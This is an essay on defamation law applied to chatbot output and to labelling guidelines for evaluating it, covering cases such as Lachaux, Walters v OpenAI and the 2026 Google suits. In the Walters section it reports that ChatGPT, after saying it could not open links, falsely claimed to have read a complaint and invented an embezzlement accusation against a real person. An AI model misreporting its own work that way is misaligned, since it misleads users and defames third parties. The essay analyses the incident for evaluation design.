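The repetition rule is harsh on people who report a dispute fairly, but English law gives some of them a defence called reportage. It can protect a neutral account of allegations that both sides are making in a political dispute, where the public has an interest in knowing that they have been made. Bercow did not rely on it. Even under the repetition rule, context and tone can reduce an allegation's meaning from guilt to something less serious, according to Casemine's *Hemming v Poulton*, a commentary on the 2025 appeal.

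### How strong is the charge?

The usual scale for those levels comes from Brooke (2002), in *Chase v Newsgroup Newspapers Ltd*. Guilt is level 1, reasonable grounds to suspect is level 2, and grounds to investigate is level 3. In June 2000 the *Sun* ran the headline "Nurse is probed over 18 deaths" about Elaine Chase, a children's nurse, and compared her with the notorious killers Beverley Allitt, a nurse, and Harold Shipman, a doctor. Police later found no grounds to suspect that Chase had hastened any child's death.

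The *Sun* tried to defend its story as true at level 2 by pointing to her suspension, her colleagues' complaints and the size of the police inquiry. The Court of Appeal would not allow this, because a publisher who alleges reasonable grounds must normally show something in the person's own conduct that justifies suspicion, and other people's accusations are not enough. The newspaper also tried to defend the story at level 3, but Brooke agreed with the trial judge that the articles clearly alleged more than that.

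The levels matter because each requires different proof. Devlin had suggested using this difference to test whether two meanings are distinct, and the test would suit an annotation guideline. Labellers would need to choose between two proposed imputations only if proving them took different facts, for example if one needed proof of theft and the other only proof of odd bookkeeping.

Judges treat the scale as approximate. In *Charman v Orion* (2007), the Court of Appeal recorded that a judge had placed a book's charge of police corruption "slightly above" level 2. In *Abdul Latif Jameel Company Limited v The Wall Street Journal Europe* (2003), the court found the border between levels 2 and 3 "somewhat blurred" and the distinction not entirely satisfactory. So two labellers who differ by one level may both have read the text reasonably.

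### Three outputs about one treasurer

Suppose that a chatbot writes about an invented man, Owen Tarrant: "Tarrant was treasurer of the sailing club from 2019 to 2022. In those years £60,000 went missing from its boat fund." Neither sentence accuses him of anything, but the treasurer looks after the money, so a reasonable reader would probably see grounds to suspect him. Inferring that he is guilty would take a further step, Devlin's second fence. A labeller who has never heard of Tarrant or the club can connect the two facts, because both are in the text.

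Without the second sentence, the output reads like a line from a club history. Members who know about the missing money may still see an innuendo in it, but a labeller from outside the club could not.

Placing two things side by side does not always link them. Judge Lewis's 2024 judgment in Dale Vince's case against the *Daily Mail*'s publisher quotes an earlier ruling on a woman whose story had appeared beside references to two notorious child-abuse cases. The judge in the earlier case accepted that some readers might make a connection. But he had to decide how a reasonable reader would understand the article, and the law assumes that such a reader has read all of it.

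Suppose the chatbot writes, "Some former members allege that Tarrant took money from the boat fund, which he denies." Under the repetition rule, this is a level 1 charge despite the denial. "Some former members want an audit of the boat fund, which Tarrant ran" is probably level 3. Labellers can see the accusation in the first version even if they know nothing about Tarrant, but without instructions some may rate it as less damaging because the chatbot is only reporting what others say. Robby Starbuck's lawsuit against Google includes outputs with the phrase "accused of", which raise the same difficulty.

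A developer may not want to suppress every sentence like this. If former members did make the allegation, an accurate, attributed report of it may be what the user needs. The label should record that the output repeats a charge of theft. Whether the chatbot should have repeated it should be decided separately.

In the last example, a user asks which of the club's officers stole from the boat fund, and the chatbot replies, "Owen Tarrant, treasurer from 2019 to 2022." The reply alone is as harmless as the line from the club history, but as an answer to that question it means that he is a thief. The meaning would be quite different if the chatbot had first corrected the user by explaining that nobody had established any theft.

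The closest ruling among the cases here is *Trkulja v Google LLC* (Kiefel, Bell and colleagues, 2018), which concerned Google searches such as "melbourne underworld criminals" that returned photographs of Michael Trkulja among those of convicted criminals. A lower court had dismissed the claim as hopeless. Australia's High Court restored it, holding that at least some of the results could convey that Trkulja was "somehow opprobriously associated" with the city's underworld (quoted in AILA's *High Court reinstates Google case*). Google had argued that reasonable users know how unpredictable image searches are. Mondaq's *Defamation update* reports that the court thought ordinary users would expect some connection between the results and the words they had typed. According to Clayton Utz's *When auto-complete goes wrong*, the court also cautioned that users' experience and understanding might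 vary a good deal.

The High Court decided only that the results were capable of a damaging meaning, and those results were a page of photographs rather than a sentence. Still, the argument seems stronger for a chatbot, because a direct reply to a question is more closely connected to the user's words than a search result is.

### What a labeller needs to see

| Output about Tarrant | Likely charge | What the labeller needs besides the output | Could a labeller who knows neither Tarrant nor the news catch it? |
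|---|---|---|---|
| His dates as treasurer, next to the missing money | Grounds to suspect theft | Nothing more | Yes |
| His dates alone | None, except to readers who know about the money | The fact that money went missing, and who knew | No |
| "Some former members allege…" | Guilt of theft | The repetition rule | Yes, but perhaps at too low a level |
| His name, in reply to "who stole?" | Guilt of theft | The user's question | Only with the question |

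The user's question is the easiest of these to supply, because the developer already has it. The record should also include the earlier conversation and any pictures or links that appeared with the answer. It should give the date and the likely readership, because the *McAlpine* ruling depended on both. For a suspected innuendo, the evaluator should write down the outside fact, where it came from and which readers would have known it.

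Bercow's tweet would be hard to label today. Tugendhat said it would mean little to a reader who knew nothing of McAlpine, the programme or the coverage. McAlpine's lawyer argued that "innocent face" suggests wrongdoing even to such a reader, and a careful labeller might well sense a hint without being able to say what the accusation is. A form that offers only "damaging" and "harmless" has no way to record this. With a third option, "hints at something I can't identify", the item could go to a colleague who reads the news from that weekend. The colleague should get a broad selection of that news, because the *Newsnight* story alone would tell them what to look for.

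## Lachaux v Independent Print: when a meaning counts as damaging

After a court determines what a statement means, it must decide whether that meaning is damaging. English judges used to judge this from the meaning alone. Since the Defamation Act 2013, they have also had to consider how the publication affected the claimant's reputation, which nobody can learn by reading an output in a test set.

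The leading case arose from a divorce. Bruno Lachaux, a French aerospace engineer, lived in the United Arab Emirates with his British wife, Afsana. After the marriage broke down, she went into hiding with their son, and a local court gave Lachaux custody. In 2013 he began a prosecution against her for abduction, and later found the boy and took him. Early in 2014 several British newspapers published allegations about how he had treated her.

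Sumption (2019), in *Lachaux (Respondent) v Independent Print Ltd and another (Appellants)*, records that a judge found eight defamatory meanings in the *Independent*'s article and 12 in the *Evening Standard*'s. The single meaning rule allows this because one article can make several charges. The articles meant, among other things, that Lachaux had been violent towards his wife, had hidden Louis's passport and had falsely accused her of abduction.

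The newspapers replied that they had not defamed Lachaux. Under section 1 of the Act, words are defamatory only if publishing them "has caused or is likely to cause serious harm" to someone's reputation. Lachaux's lawyers argued that this was still a test of the words themselves, which now had to tend to cause serious harm rather than just some harm. The newspapers argued that he had to show that publication had caused serious harm or probably would.

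### Judging by the words alone

The usual common-law test comes from *Sim v Stretch* (1936). A housemaid, Edith Saville, had gone back to work for a former employer, who telegraphed the household she had left to ask for her possessions and "the money you borrowed, also her wages". The man who received the telegram sued, saying it made him look so short of money that he had to borrow from his maid.

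The House of Lords found nothing defamatory in it. Lord Atkin proposed asking whether the words would tend to lower the claimant in the "estimation of right-thinking members of society generally". He also warned against treating bad manners or discourtesy as attacks on character. Judges repeated the test for decades, usually without the warning.

Tugendhat (2010), in *Thornton v Telegraph Media Group Ltd*, combined the two. The journalist Lynn Barber had reviewed Sarah Thornton's book about the art world. Barber wrote that Thornton let interviewees read and alter what she said about them, a practice journalists call "copy approval" and disapprove of. The review also implied that Thornton had dishonestly claimed to have interviewed Barber. The newspaper accepted that the charge of dishonesty was defamatory. Tugendhat ruled that the charge about copy approval was not, and that even if it could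 be, it was too slight to count.

He held that every definition of "defamatory" must include a threshold of seriousness. Under his definition, a statement may be defamatory if it "substantially affects in an adverse manner the attitude of other people" towards the claimant, or tends to do so. He preferred "attitude" to Atkin's "estimation" so that the test would cover how people would treat the claimant as well as what they would privately think.

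Tugendhat discusses two rulings by another judge, Sharp, that show what falls short of being defamatory. In one, the claimant complained that a diary item made her seem rude about Paul McCartney and Annie Lennox for promoting vegetarianism. Sharp struck out the claim because people may hold and express such views. In the other, a newspaper had said that the claimant, a tennis player, lost 54 professional matches in a row. Sharp thought such an allegation might hurt a player's pride rather than his reputation, because somebody has to come last. Labellers asked to mark "negative" statements about real people would probably mark both.

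*Simon Blake & Ors v Laurence Fox* (Warby, 2025) gives the current common-law test in two parts. The meaning must attribute to the person behaviour or views contrary to the common, shared views of society, and it must tend to have a substantially adverse effect on how people would treat that person. Each part would convert easily into a question on a labelling form.

The first question would miss some damaging statements, though. In 1934 the judge Slesser said that words can also defame people by making others shun them for something that is not their fault. He mentioned insanity, certain diseases and, in the case before him, being raped. If a chatbot invents a psychiatric diagnosis for a named teacher, it doesn't accuse her of doing anything wrong, but parents may treat her differently. Tugendhat expected most such claims to be brought nowadays as misuse of private information. A labelling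 scheme could give such statements their own category, so that labellers don't have to label illness as misconduct or the output as harmless.

### What the Supreme Court decided

In *Lachaux*, the court accepted the newspapers' legal argument but ruled against them. Lord Sumption held, and the other four judges agreed, that section 1 requires a court to look at the actual facts about a statement's impact as well as the meaning of its words.

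His first reason was the wording. "Has caused" refers to something that happened, and "likely to cause" sits beside it, so it must refer to harm that will probably happen. He also relied on the next part of the section, which requires a business to show serious financial loss, because nobody can work out a company's losses from the words of an article.

Sumption's last reason was that Lachaux's reading would have changed the law very little. The common law presumed that defamatory words did some damage, and the publisher could not rebut the presumption. A grave accusation therefore counted as defamatory even if hardly anyone read it or no reader believed it, and those facts could only reduce the damages. Sumption thought Parliament had plainly meant to make them part of the test.

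Courts had already begun to move that way. The *Wall Street Journal*'s publisher had accused a Saudi claimant online of funding terrorism, but only five people in England and Wales had read the statement. In 2005 the Court of Appeal stopped the claim as an abuse of process because so little was at stake, however bad the accusation.

Lachaux still won, without calling readers to testify that they now thought less of him. Warby, the trial judge, had inferred serious harm from the gravity of the allegations, the size of the readership, and the fact that the articles had reached at least one person in Britain who knew Lachaux and probably others who knew him or would come to know him. The newspapers objected to counting future acquaintances. Sumption answered that an article harms a man's reputation even with a reader who knows nothing else about him. Someone who asks a chatbot about a prospective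 tenant is in the same position.

Sumption also kept an older rule that a publisher cannot use other publications of the same accusation to show that the claimant's reputation was already damaged. An evaluator who followed this rule would not rate an accusation as less damaging just because it was already widespread online.

### Whose opinion of the claimant matters?

Thornton seems to have shared Barber's low opinion of copy approval. Tugendhat said that made no difference, because the court had to apply the standards of society generally, not those of journalists.

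He cites an earlier case that shows how a group's values can still matter indirectly. In 1920 a trade union official said that a Grimsby trawler skipper had asked the owners for a ship during a strike. Looking for work was not wrong by society's standards. But the skipper had voted for the strike, so the words accused him of underhand disloyalty, which people in general despise whatever they think of strikes. The judge found for the skipper on that basis.

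American law gives such groups more weight. In *Peck v. Tribune* (1909), the US Supreme Court considered a whiskey advertisement in a Chicago newspaper that showed a woman's portrait above the name of a nurse, who said she had used the product for years and given it to patients. The portrait was of a different woman, who was not a nurse and never drank alcohol. The lower courts rejected her claim, and the appeal court pointed out that there was no general consensus that drinking whiskey was wrong.

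Holmes, writing for the Supreme Court, thought this irrelevant, since "no conduct is hated by all". He wrote that liability was "not a question of a majority vote", and that it was enough if the advertisement would plainly lower her in the eyes of a sizeable and "respectable" group. The court sent the case back so that she could put her case to a jury. She would probably have lost under the English test unless readers knew that she campaigned against alcohol, in which case the advertisement would have implied hypocrisy, as the remark about the skipper implied disloyalty.

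Majority voting among labellers follows neither rule. Suppose 20 people label the whiskey advertisement, and only the four who object to alcohol say it would damage her. The combined label is "harmless". Holmes would have asked whether those four came from a substantial and respectable group. An English judge might agree with the other 16, but would decide by asking what right-thinking people would think rather than by counting votes. Surveys can measure how many people find something discreditable, but someone still has to decide which of them are respectable or right-thinking.

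### Categories that American courts presume to be damaging

Except in cases of defamation per se, where the law presumes harm, claimants in most American states must show financial loss, according to *Tort Law* (2013), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*. New York's highest court recognises four categories of defamation per se:

- an accusation of a serious crime
- a statement that tends to injure people in their trade, business or profession
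- a claim that someone has a "loathsome disease"
- an allegation that a woman is unchaste

English law had a similar list for slander, which is spoken defamation. Parliament dropped disease and unchastity from it in 2013.

For about 30 years, New York's intermediate appeal courts treated a false statement that someone was gay as a fifth category. Mercure (2012), in *Yonaty v. Mincolla*, ended this practice in one of those courts. A woman had heard that a man was gay or bisexual and told a close friend of his girlfriend's family, hoping the girlfriend would find out. He said the rumor destroyed the relationship. He claimed no financial loss, so his case depended on the presumption.

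Mercure wrote that the old rule rested on the false premise that being gay is shameful, and that it equated gay people with criminals. New York had banned discrimination based on sexual orientation in 2002 and legalised same-sex marriage in 2011. Whether words are defamatory depends on "the temper of the times", and public attitudes had changed since a court ruled on the question in 1984. The man lost his case. In December 2020 the court that made the 1984 ruling abandoned it too, as New York Appellate Digest's *A False Imputation of Homosexuality Is Not Defamation Per Se* (2020) reports. The new opinion, which The Volokh Conspiracy quotes, refers to a "veritable sea change in social attitudes".

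Mercure accepted that prejudice survived, but he would not base the rule on some people's prejudice. Under that approach, a labeller's answer can depend on how the question is worded. Someone in a hostile town could truthfully answer yes if asked whether a false statement that a man is gay would damage his standing, but no if asked whether it would lower him in the eyes of right-thinking people. A developer may still want to catch the output because it could put the man in danger, and could use a label for sensitive personal information to do so without calling him disgraced.

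The guideline also needs to specify that current attitudes apply. Otherwise, a model judge trained on a century of American case law could reproduce the old answer, because far more of the rulings on this point in its training data date from before 2012 than after it.

The first two categories are attractive as labels because labellers will probably agree more often on whether a sentence alleges a serious crime than on whether it is "damaging". But the list leaves gaps. The charge that Lachaux was violent to his wife would fit the first category, but the charge that he hid his son's passport does not clearly fit any. An accusation of racism often won't fit any either, although an English court held one defamatory at common law in *Blake v Fox*. The categories would work better as a quick way to identify the worst outputs, with the general test used for everything else.

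### One reader or a million

No court in England and Wales has considered a defamation claim over generative AI output, according to Cleary, in *3 potential ways generative AI could lead to defamation claims*. Commentators can therefore only predict how section 1 would apply. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects claimants to struggle if the only reader did not believe the output.

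Suppose a chatbot writes, "Lena Hartwell lost her pharmacist's licence in 2021 for selling patients' medication." Hartwell is invented, and in this example the statement is false. It alleges a crime and professional misconduct, and it passes both parts of Warby's common-law test. The table shows how the statement might affect her reputation with different readers.

| Who reads the sentence | Do the words tend to damage her? | Could she show serious harm? |
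|---|---|---|
| One journalist, who checks the register and disbelieves it | Yes | Very unlikely |
| One employer, who believes it and drops her from a shortlist | Yes | Perhaps |
| A million people, many of whom believe it | Yes | Almost certainly |
| A million people, none of whom believe it | Yes | Doubtful |

The second row is the hardest to predict. In *Blake v Fox*, Warby lists the usual factors in judging harm: the gravity of the allegation, the scale of publication, who the readers were and the claimant's position. One reader who could offer the claimant a job may matter more than a thousand other readers. A small audience is still a serious obstacle, though. In *Defamation in the digital age*, Milliner (2025) describes how the High Court struck out a claim over a Facebook post that about 50 people saw during a family quarrel.

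A joke that changes a statement's meaning is also different from a statement that readers don't believe. After three people called the actor Laurence Fox a racist on Twitter, he called each of them a paedophile. One of his tweets repeated most of its target's wording, with "paedophile" in place of "racist". The Court of Appeal held that a reasonable reader would recognise the parody, so that tweet was not defamatory even at common law. The other two tweets were defamatory at common law, and the court later agreed that they had caused serious harm, though it halved the damages to £45,000 each. A labeller can spot the parody if shown the tweet Fox was copying, but can't tell from the text how many readers believed the other two.

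Only the people testing a benchmark output read it, so its label can record only a tendency to damage. This is the common-law sense of "defamatory", which is wider than the sense in the 2013 Act. Testers can also measure how often a model produces the sentence about Hartwell, but that rate does not show how many people would read it. Suppose the sentence appears in 2% of answers about her, so that the benchmark score is 2% however many people ask. If 50 people ask about her in a year, on average one of them will see it, and if the errors are independent there is about a 64% chance that at least one will. If she is famous and 50 million people ask, about a million will see it.

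After release, a developer could estimate the audience from its usage records. An outsider would find this much harder because, as Tedone points out, answers can differ substantially even between users who type similar prompts. Google, for instance, disputes Robby Starbuck's figure of 2.8 million. Ranking errors by likely readership would put the famous Hartwell far ahead of the unknown one, even though the unknown Hartwell's only reader may be the employer with the shortlist, who has no other information.

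## Walters v OpenAI: a reader who knew the chatbot made things up

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling money from the Second Amendment Foundation (SAF), which campaigns for gun rights. The only reader of that output, Frederick Riehl, had plenty of other information. He sat on SAF's board, had been friends with Walters for over a decade, and edited AmmoLand.com, a news site for supporters of gun rights.

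Walters sued OpenAI in June 2023. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes the suit as apparently the first to allege that a chatbot produced defamatory content. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, granted OpenAI summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. One of her reasons was that the output had no defamatory meaning, even though it named Walters and described a lawsuit against him for fraud and theft.

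### What Riehl asked and what ChatGPT answered

On 3 May 2023 SAF and others sued Robert Ferguson, the attorney general of Washington state, over his office's investigations of them. Riehl had a press release about the case, with a link to the complaint, the document that sets out the accusations. He wanted ChatGPT to summarise the complaint. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) gives the sequence from the chat logs:

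1. Riehl pasted in sections of the complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately.
2. In a new chat he gave only the link and asked for a list of the accusations. ChatGPT replied that it had no internet access and could not read or retrieve documents.
3. He entered the link again. ChatGPT apologised, claimed to have reviewed the document, and described a case about embezzlement by an unnamed SAF treasurer.
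4. He asked "can you read this" and gave the link once more. ChatGPT answered yes, and this time it named the defendant as Mark Walters.
5. He asked for the paragraph about Walters, and ChatGPT wrote one.
6. Later he asked about news reports of the case. ChatGPT replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021 and that it had no information on any.

Walters had never been treasurer of SAF, which Alan Gottlieb heads, and SAF had not sued him. *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025) adds that ChatGPT produced the full text of a complaint in *Gottlieb v. Walters*, a case that did not exist.

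Riehl searched online for the accusation and found nothing. The case number ChatGPT had given him belonged to an unrelated case. He then called Gottlieb, who told him the story was "completely made up". All this took about an hour and a half, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a law firm's summary of the ruling. Riehl never published the accusation. The next day he and Walters each retyped the requests word for word, and ChatGPT did not repeat the accusation. A tester who collected one answer per prompt could therefore easily have missed the error.

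Riehl had seen several warnings. A line under the text box said that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". The terms of use, which he had accepted twice, contained a similar warning and advised users to check the output. He also knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes gave answers he called "flat-out fictional".

### The "actual facts" test

To win in Georgia, Walters had to show that a reader could reasonably take the output to state "actual facts" about him, or to report things he had actually done. In its brief, OpenAI traces this test to *Pring v. Penthouse* (1982), a federal ruling on a magazine's lurid fantasy about a beauty queen. The test helps courts deal with fiction and satire, which can contain sentences that would be serious accusations if taken literally.

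The best-known example is a parody advertisement in *Hustler* magazine, which suggested that the preacher Jerry Falwell gave sermons drunk and had had sex with his mother in an outhouse (Calvert, 2025, *Suing OpenAI for ChatGPT-Produced Defamation*). A jury rejected his libel claim because no reasonable reader would take this as fact, but awarded him damages for emotional distress. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the US Supreme Court accepted the jury's view of the parody and overturned the damages.

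Two years later, in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.*, the Supreme Court refused to exempt everything called opinion from defamation law. A newspaper column had suggested that a school wrestling coach lied under oath about a brawl at a match, and the newspaper defended the column as opinion. The court reasoned that someone who writes "In my opinion Jones is a liar" still implies a fact about Jones, and that evidence could settle whether the coach had lied. It kept the protection for statements that nobody could reasonably interpret as stating actual facts, such as parody and wild exaggeration.

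Both cases depend on whether the words make a factual claim. The output about Walters looked like what Riehl had asked for, a summary of a legal document, rather than a joke or an exaggeration. OpenAI therefore needed a different reason why nobody would take it as fact.

### The reader in Riehl's position, and Riehl himself

Cason wrote that "a reasonable user like Riehl", who knew from experience that ChatGPT could invent things and had received repeated warnings, would not have believed that the output was stating actual facts "without attempting to verify it" (quoted in Goldman, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). She also relied on the fact that Riehl did not believe the output.

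OpenAI's brief argued under separate headings that a reasonable person in Riehl's position would not have believed the output and that Riehl, its only reader, did not believe it. OpenAI could have made the first argument even if the output had fooled Riehl, and the second even if there had been no warnings.

In an English court, Riehl's disbelief would be relevant to whether the statement caused serious harm, not to what the words meant. Utah's draft jury instruction has jurors consider what the recipient understood, but a recipient can understand an accusation without believing it.

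Riehl's beliefs are also less clear than they first appear. Both sides quote his deposition, the sworn questioning before trial. OpenAI quotes him as saying he knew at once that ChatGPT was giving him "the wrong information". Walters quotes him calling the statements "very convincing" and saying "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". Walters also cites Riehl's testimony that he did not know the statements were false until he spoke to Gottlieb.

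These accounts can be reconciled because they concern two different imputations. Riehl immediately disbelieved that SAF's complaint against the attorney general, Ferguson, accused Walters of embezzlement, because he knew it did not accuse Walters of anything. But he suspected for a while that ChatGPT had come across another lawsuit that did accuse Walters of embezzlement, and he took this seriously enough to ask a business partner about it and then call Gottlieb. OpenAI acknowledges his testimony about this suspicion in a footnote and replies that no reasonable user would have read the output that way. Georgia courts must view the facts in the light most favourable to the side resisting summary judgment, so Riehl's state of mind was difficult to settle without a jury.

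The phrase "without attempting to verify it" raises a further problem, because people verify statements that they take as factual claims and think might be false. Nobody who understood the *Hustler* parody would have called Falwell's church to check it. Riehl's searches and his call to Gottlieb suggest that he read the output as a factual claim from an unreliable source. If so, Cason's reasoning addresses whether a sensible reader would rely on the claim without checking it, which is a different question from the one in the parody cases.

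### Which reader can an evaluator reproduce?

An evaluator can imitate the hypothetical reader. Labellers would need the whole conversation, the notices on the screen, the chatbot's known limits and a short description of the user. They could then judge whether a reasonable person in the user's position would take the output as a claim about what really happened.

An evaluator cannot establish whether Riehl himself believed the output. That would require questioning him, and in this case the two sides still disagreed about the answer after a long deposition. Asking labellers whether they believe the output would show only what the labellers believe.

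Someone still has to decide which of Riehl's knowledge and circumstances the hypothetical reader shares. In *McAlpine*, the judge gave the reasonable reader the general knowledge of Sally Bercow's many thousands of followers, but in *Walters* the only reader was Riehl. A description that includes only the warnings and some experience of ChatGPT's errors fits a very large number of users. Adding access to the real complaint, a seat on SAF's board and a long friendship with Walters would make the hypothetical reader almost identical to Riehl.

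The sentence Goldman quotes mentions only experience and warnings. OpenAI also stressed in its brief that Riehl had the complaint and could easily check the output against it. If that access made no difference to the ruling, the ruling applies much more broadly.

### Fault and damages

Cason wrote that her finding on meaning "alone is sufficient" for OpenAI to win, as quoted in Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response* (2025). But she also ruled against Walters on fault and damages, so he would have lost even if she had found the output defamatory.

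In Georgia, every defamation claimant must prove at least negligence, meaning that the publisher used less skill and care than a reasonable publisher in the same position would have. Walters offered no evidence of what such a publisher would have done. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*, his lawyer argued that a prudent man would not release a system that "makes up random false statements about others". Cason answered that this would make developers liable for every error, however careful they had been. OpenAI's expert had testified, without contradiction, that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. Goldman remarks that a company of OpenAI's size more or less sets the standard by which courts will judge it.

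Public figures must meet a higher standard, called "actual malice", which has nothing to do with spite. They must show by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Some people are so famous that they count as public figures for all purposes. "Limited-purpose" public figures have taken part in a particular public controversy and must meet the higher standard only for statements connected with it. Walters argued that there had been no controversy about embezzlement at SAF until ChatGPT invented one. Cason nevertheless treated him as a limited-purpose public figure on gun rights, and found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this output would probably be false.

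OpenAI offered the warnings as proof of care. Walters said they proved that OpenAI knew it was circulating falsehoods, and he quoted its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth". Cason agreed with OpenAI, because knowing that a system sometimes makes mistakes does not mean knowing that a particular answer is probably wrong.

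Walters testified that the output did him no harm, which rebutted any presumption of harm. He could not get punitive damages because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

### Would a general warning protect every answer?

The result is easy to defend on its facts. The only person who read the output had good reasons to doubt it and discovered the truth the same day. The conversation also contained what OpenAI's expert called "clear warnings, contradictions and other red flags". A reasonable reader takes in the whole text, and would have reason to be suspicious if a chatbot's replies first stated that it couldn't open a link and later that it had read the document.

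Calvert, a legal commentator who had been uneasy about OpenAI's arguments before the ruling, came to support the outcome. In AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), he argues that it encourages developers to warn users and reduce errors, and encourages journalists to check what chatbots tell them. It is doubtful that the ruling on meaning alone encourages developers to reduce errors, because a developer whose warnings remove any defamatory meaning wins without having to show that it did anything about errors. In January 2025 Calvert had warned that if judges accepted the argument from disclaimers, suits against AI companies would become "impossible to win" so long as the companies gave enough warnings. Goldman likewise says of the ruling that if disclaimers are enough, "this litigation genre is moot".

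The older cases partly support this worry. OpenAI cited rulings in which cautious language had protected a statement. Walters replied with *Smith v. Stewart*, a 2008 Georgia ruling about a novel. Under that ruling, a label such as "fiction" does not settle whether readers could take a passage as factual. His brief compared ChatGPT to a neighbourhood gossip who begins each story with "I don't know if this is true or not, but…". He added that the statements in OpenAI's cited rulings were opinions, predictions or advice, whereas ChatGPT had presented the embezzlement as fact and OpenAI had added only generic warnings. This argument is mostly persuasive, but OpenAI quotes one of the rulings as relying on a disclaimer about the accuracy of "any information reported therein", which also sounds fairly generic.

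With a warning about a specific statement, the reader knows what to doubt. If a chatbot writes "I can't open this link, so the following is a guess", a reasonable reader will treat the summary as a guess. The general warning under the text box appears with every answer, true or false, so it cannot help a reader tell which answers are false.

ChatGPT gave Riehl more specific warnings, but their timing weakened them. It first warned that it had no internet access, then withdrew that warning by claiming to have read the document. Riehl testified that this was why he stopped believing the warning. The message about September 2021 appeared in the chat only after ChatGPT had named Walters. A reader who stopped at the accusation would not have seen it there, though other OpenAI pages gave similar information.

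Earlier in the case, OpenAI argued more broadly that AI-generated content is by nature "probabilistic and not always factual", as quoted in MediaPost's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal Of Radio Host's Libel Lawsuit*. But how a sentence was produced does not determine how people read it, since a generated accusation can look exactly like one that a lawyer drafted. In the published passages of her reasoning on meaning, Cason relies on the warnings and the user's knowledge, which do concern the reader.

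Users without Riehl's knowledge may well read such an answer differently. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model he used, could not go online. Current chatbots can open links, so users will often not get a warning sign as obvious as the one Riehl saw. On the law blog Inforrm, Tedone expects Cason's assumption about reasonable users to become harder to defend as people trust chatbots more and check them less, despite disclaimers. The effect of warnings came before the courts again in 2026, in cases over Google's AI answers.

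### The same words, two labels

Suppose the manager of a radio station is thinking of carrying Walters's programme and receives the same output as Riehl. She has never used a chatbot before and knows nothing about SAF's finances, so she has far less reason than Riehl to doubt the accusation. The table compares the labels the output would get on a narrow reading of the ruling, in which the user's own knowledge matters, and on a broad one, in which the general warning is enough.

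| Reader | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Riehl | Not a statement of fact | Not a statement of fact |
| A regular user who has seen ChatGPT invent things but knows nothing about SAF | Could go either way | Not a statement of fact |
| The station manager | Damaging statement of fact | Not a statement of fact |

The broad reading would make a poor labelling rule because it treats all readers alike and gives nearly every output the same label. Suppose that labellers who see only the conversation find a damaging factual claim about a real person in 40 of 500 test outputs. If the developer adds a disclaimer under the text box and the labellers apply the broad reading, the count falls to zero, even though the model is as likely as before to call someone an embezzler.

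The narrow reading is more useful, but testers have to specify a reader for each label. A tester could write two short profiles, one of a newcomer with no outside information and one of an experienced user who has seen the chatbot make mistakes, and have a separate group label the same 500 outputs for each profile. If the newcomer group labels 40 outputs damaging and the experienced-user group labels only 15 of those 40 damaging, a single combined label would not show that the other 25 are safe only with readers who already know to be careful.

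Neither profile should include Riehl's copy of the complaint unless the test is about users who have the source. Someone who can check a summary against the original is well protected, but many people ask for a summary because they don't intend to read the original.

The record should also keep the user's part in causing the error separate from the answer's meaning. Dori (2025), in *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI*, reports that Cason cited expert testimony that Riehl's prompting techniques and his choice to ignore the warnings had contributed to the false output. Riehl's part is relevant to how heavily the error should count against the model, since he entered the link three times before ChatGPT named Walters, but it does not change the answer's meaning. If he had forwarded only that answer to the station manager, she would have seen neither his prompts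 nor the line under the text box.

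## Google's AI answers in court in 2026: whether a warning changes the meaning

Google has argued, much as OpenAI did about ChatGPT, that sensible users do not simply take its AI answers as fact. In 2026 two American judges let lawsuits against the company over false statements in such answers continue, and a German court ordered it to stop making several such statements. Google made this argument in all three cases, relying on warnings in the American ones and mainly on the links beside the answer in the German one.

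No court accepted the argument. But the American judges only postponed the question until they had evidence, and the German judges found no notice of possible errors in the answers before them. The courts have therefore not settled how a visible warning affects the meaning of an accusation.

### The accusations

Robby Starbuck, an activist and filmmaker, sued Google in Delaware over 22 outputs from its AI tools, which he dates between 14 August and 17 October 2025. Adams lists them in her opinion. According to several, women had accused Starbuck of sexual assault, and according to one, he had shot a man in the leg with a 9mm handgun and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. Four repeat the claim that he was involved in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Some mention an ex-wife who does not exist. Starbuck says the tools invented all of this and the sources they cited, and Google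 does not contend that any of it is true.

James Keene describes himself as a former FBI operative, and the Apple TV series *Black Bird* dramatised his story. He sued Google over AI Overviews, the generated summaries shown with its search results. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that Google described him in May 2025 as serving a life sentence without parole, and later as serving a life sentence for the murders of three women.

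The German claimants were a Munich publishing house and its subsidiary, which sell books and magazines through an online shop called Verlagshaus24. On 20 January 2026 someone searched for the shop's name together with "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam", a word that Google's autocomplete offered. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and said the shop was known for dubious business practices. It also linked the publishers to other firms and accused them of luring customers into subscriptions without their knowledge.

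### Google's argument at full strength

In a 12 January 2026 brief in Keene's case, Google said that the disclaimers on AI Overviews would stop ordinary users from believing that the answers conveyed facts, as Mealey's *Google* (2026) reports. Google also called the overviews starting points for research.

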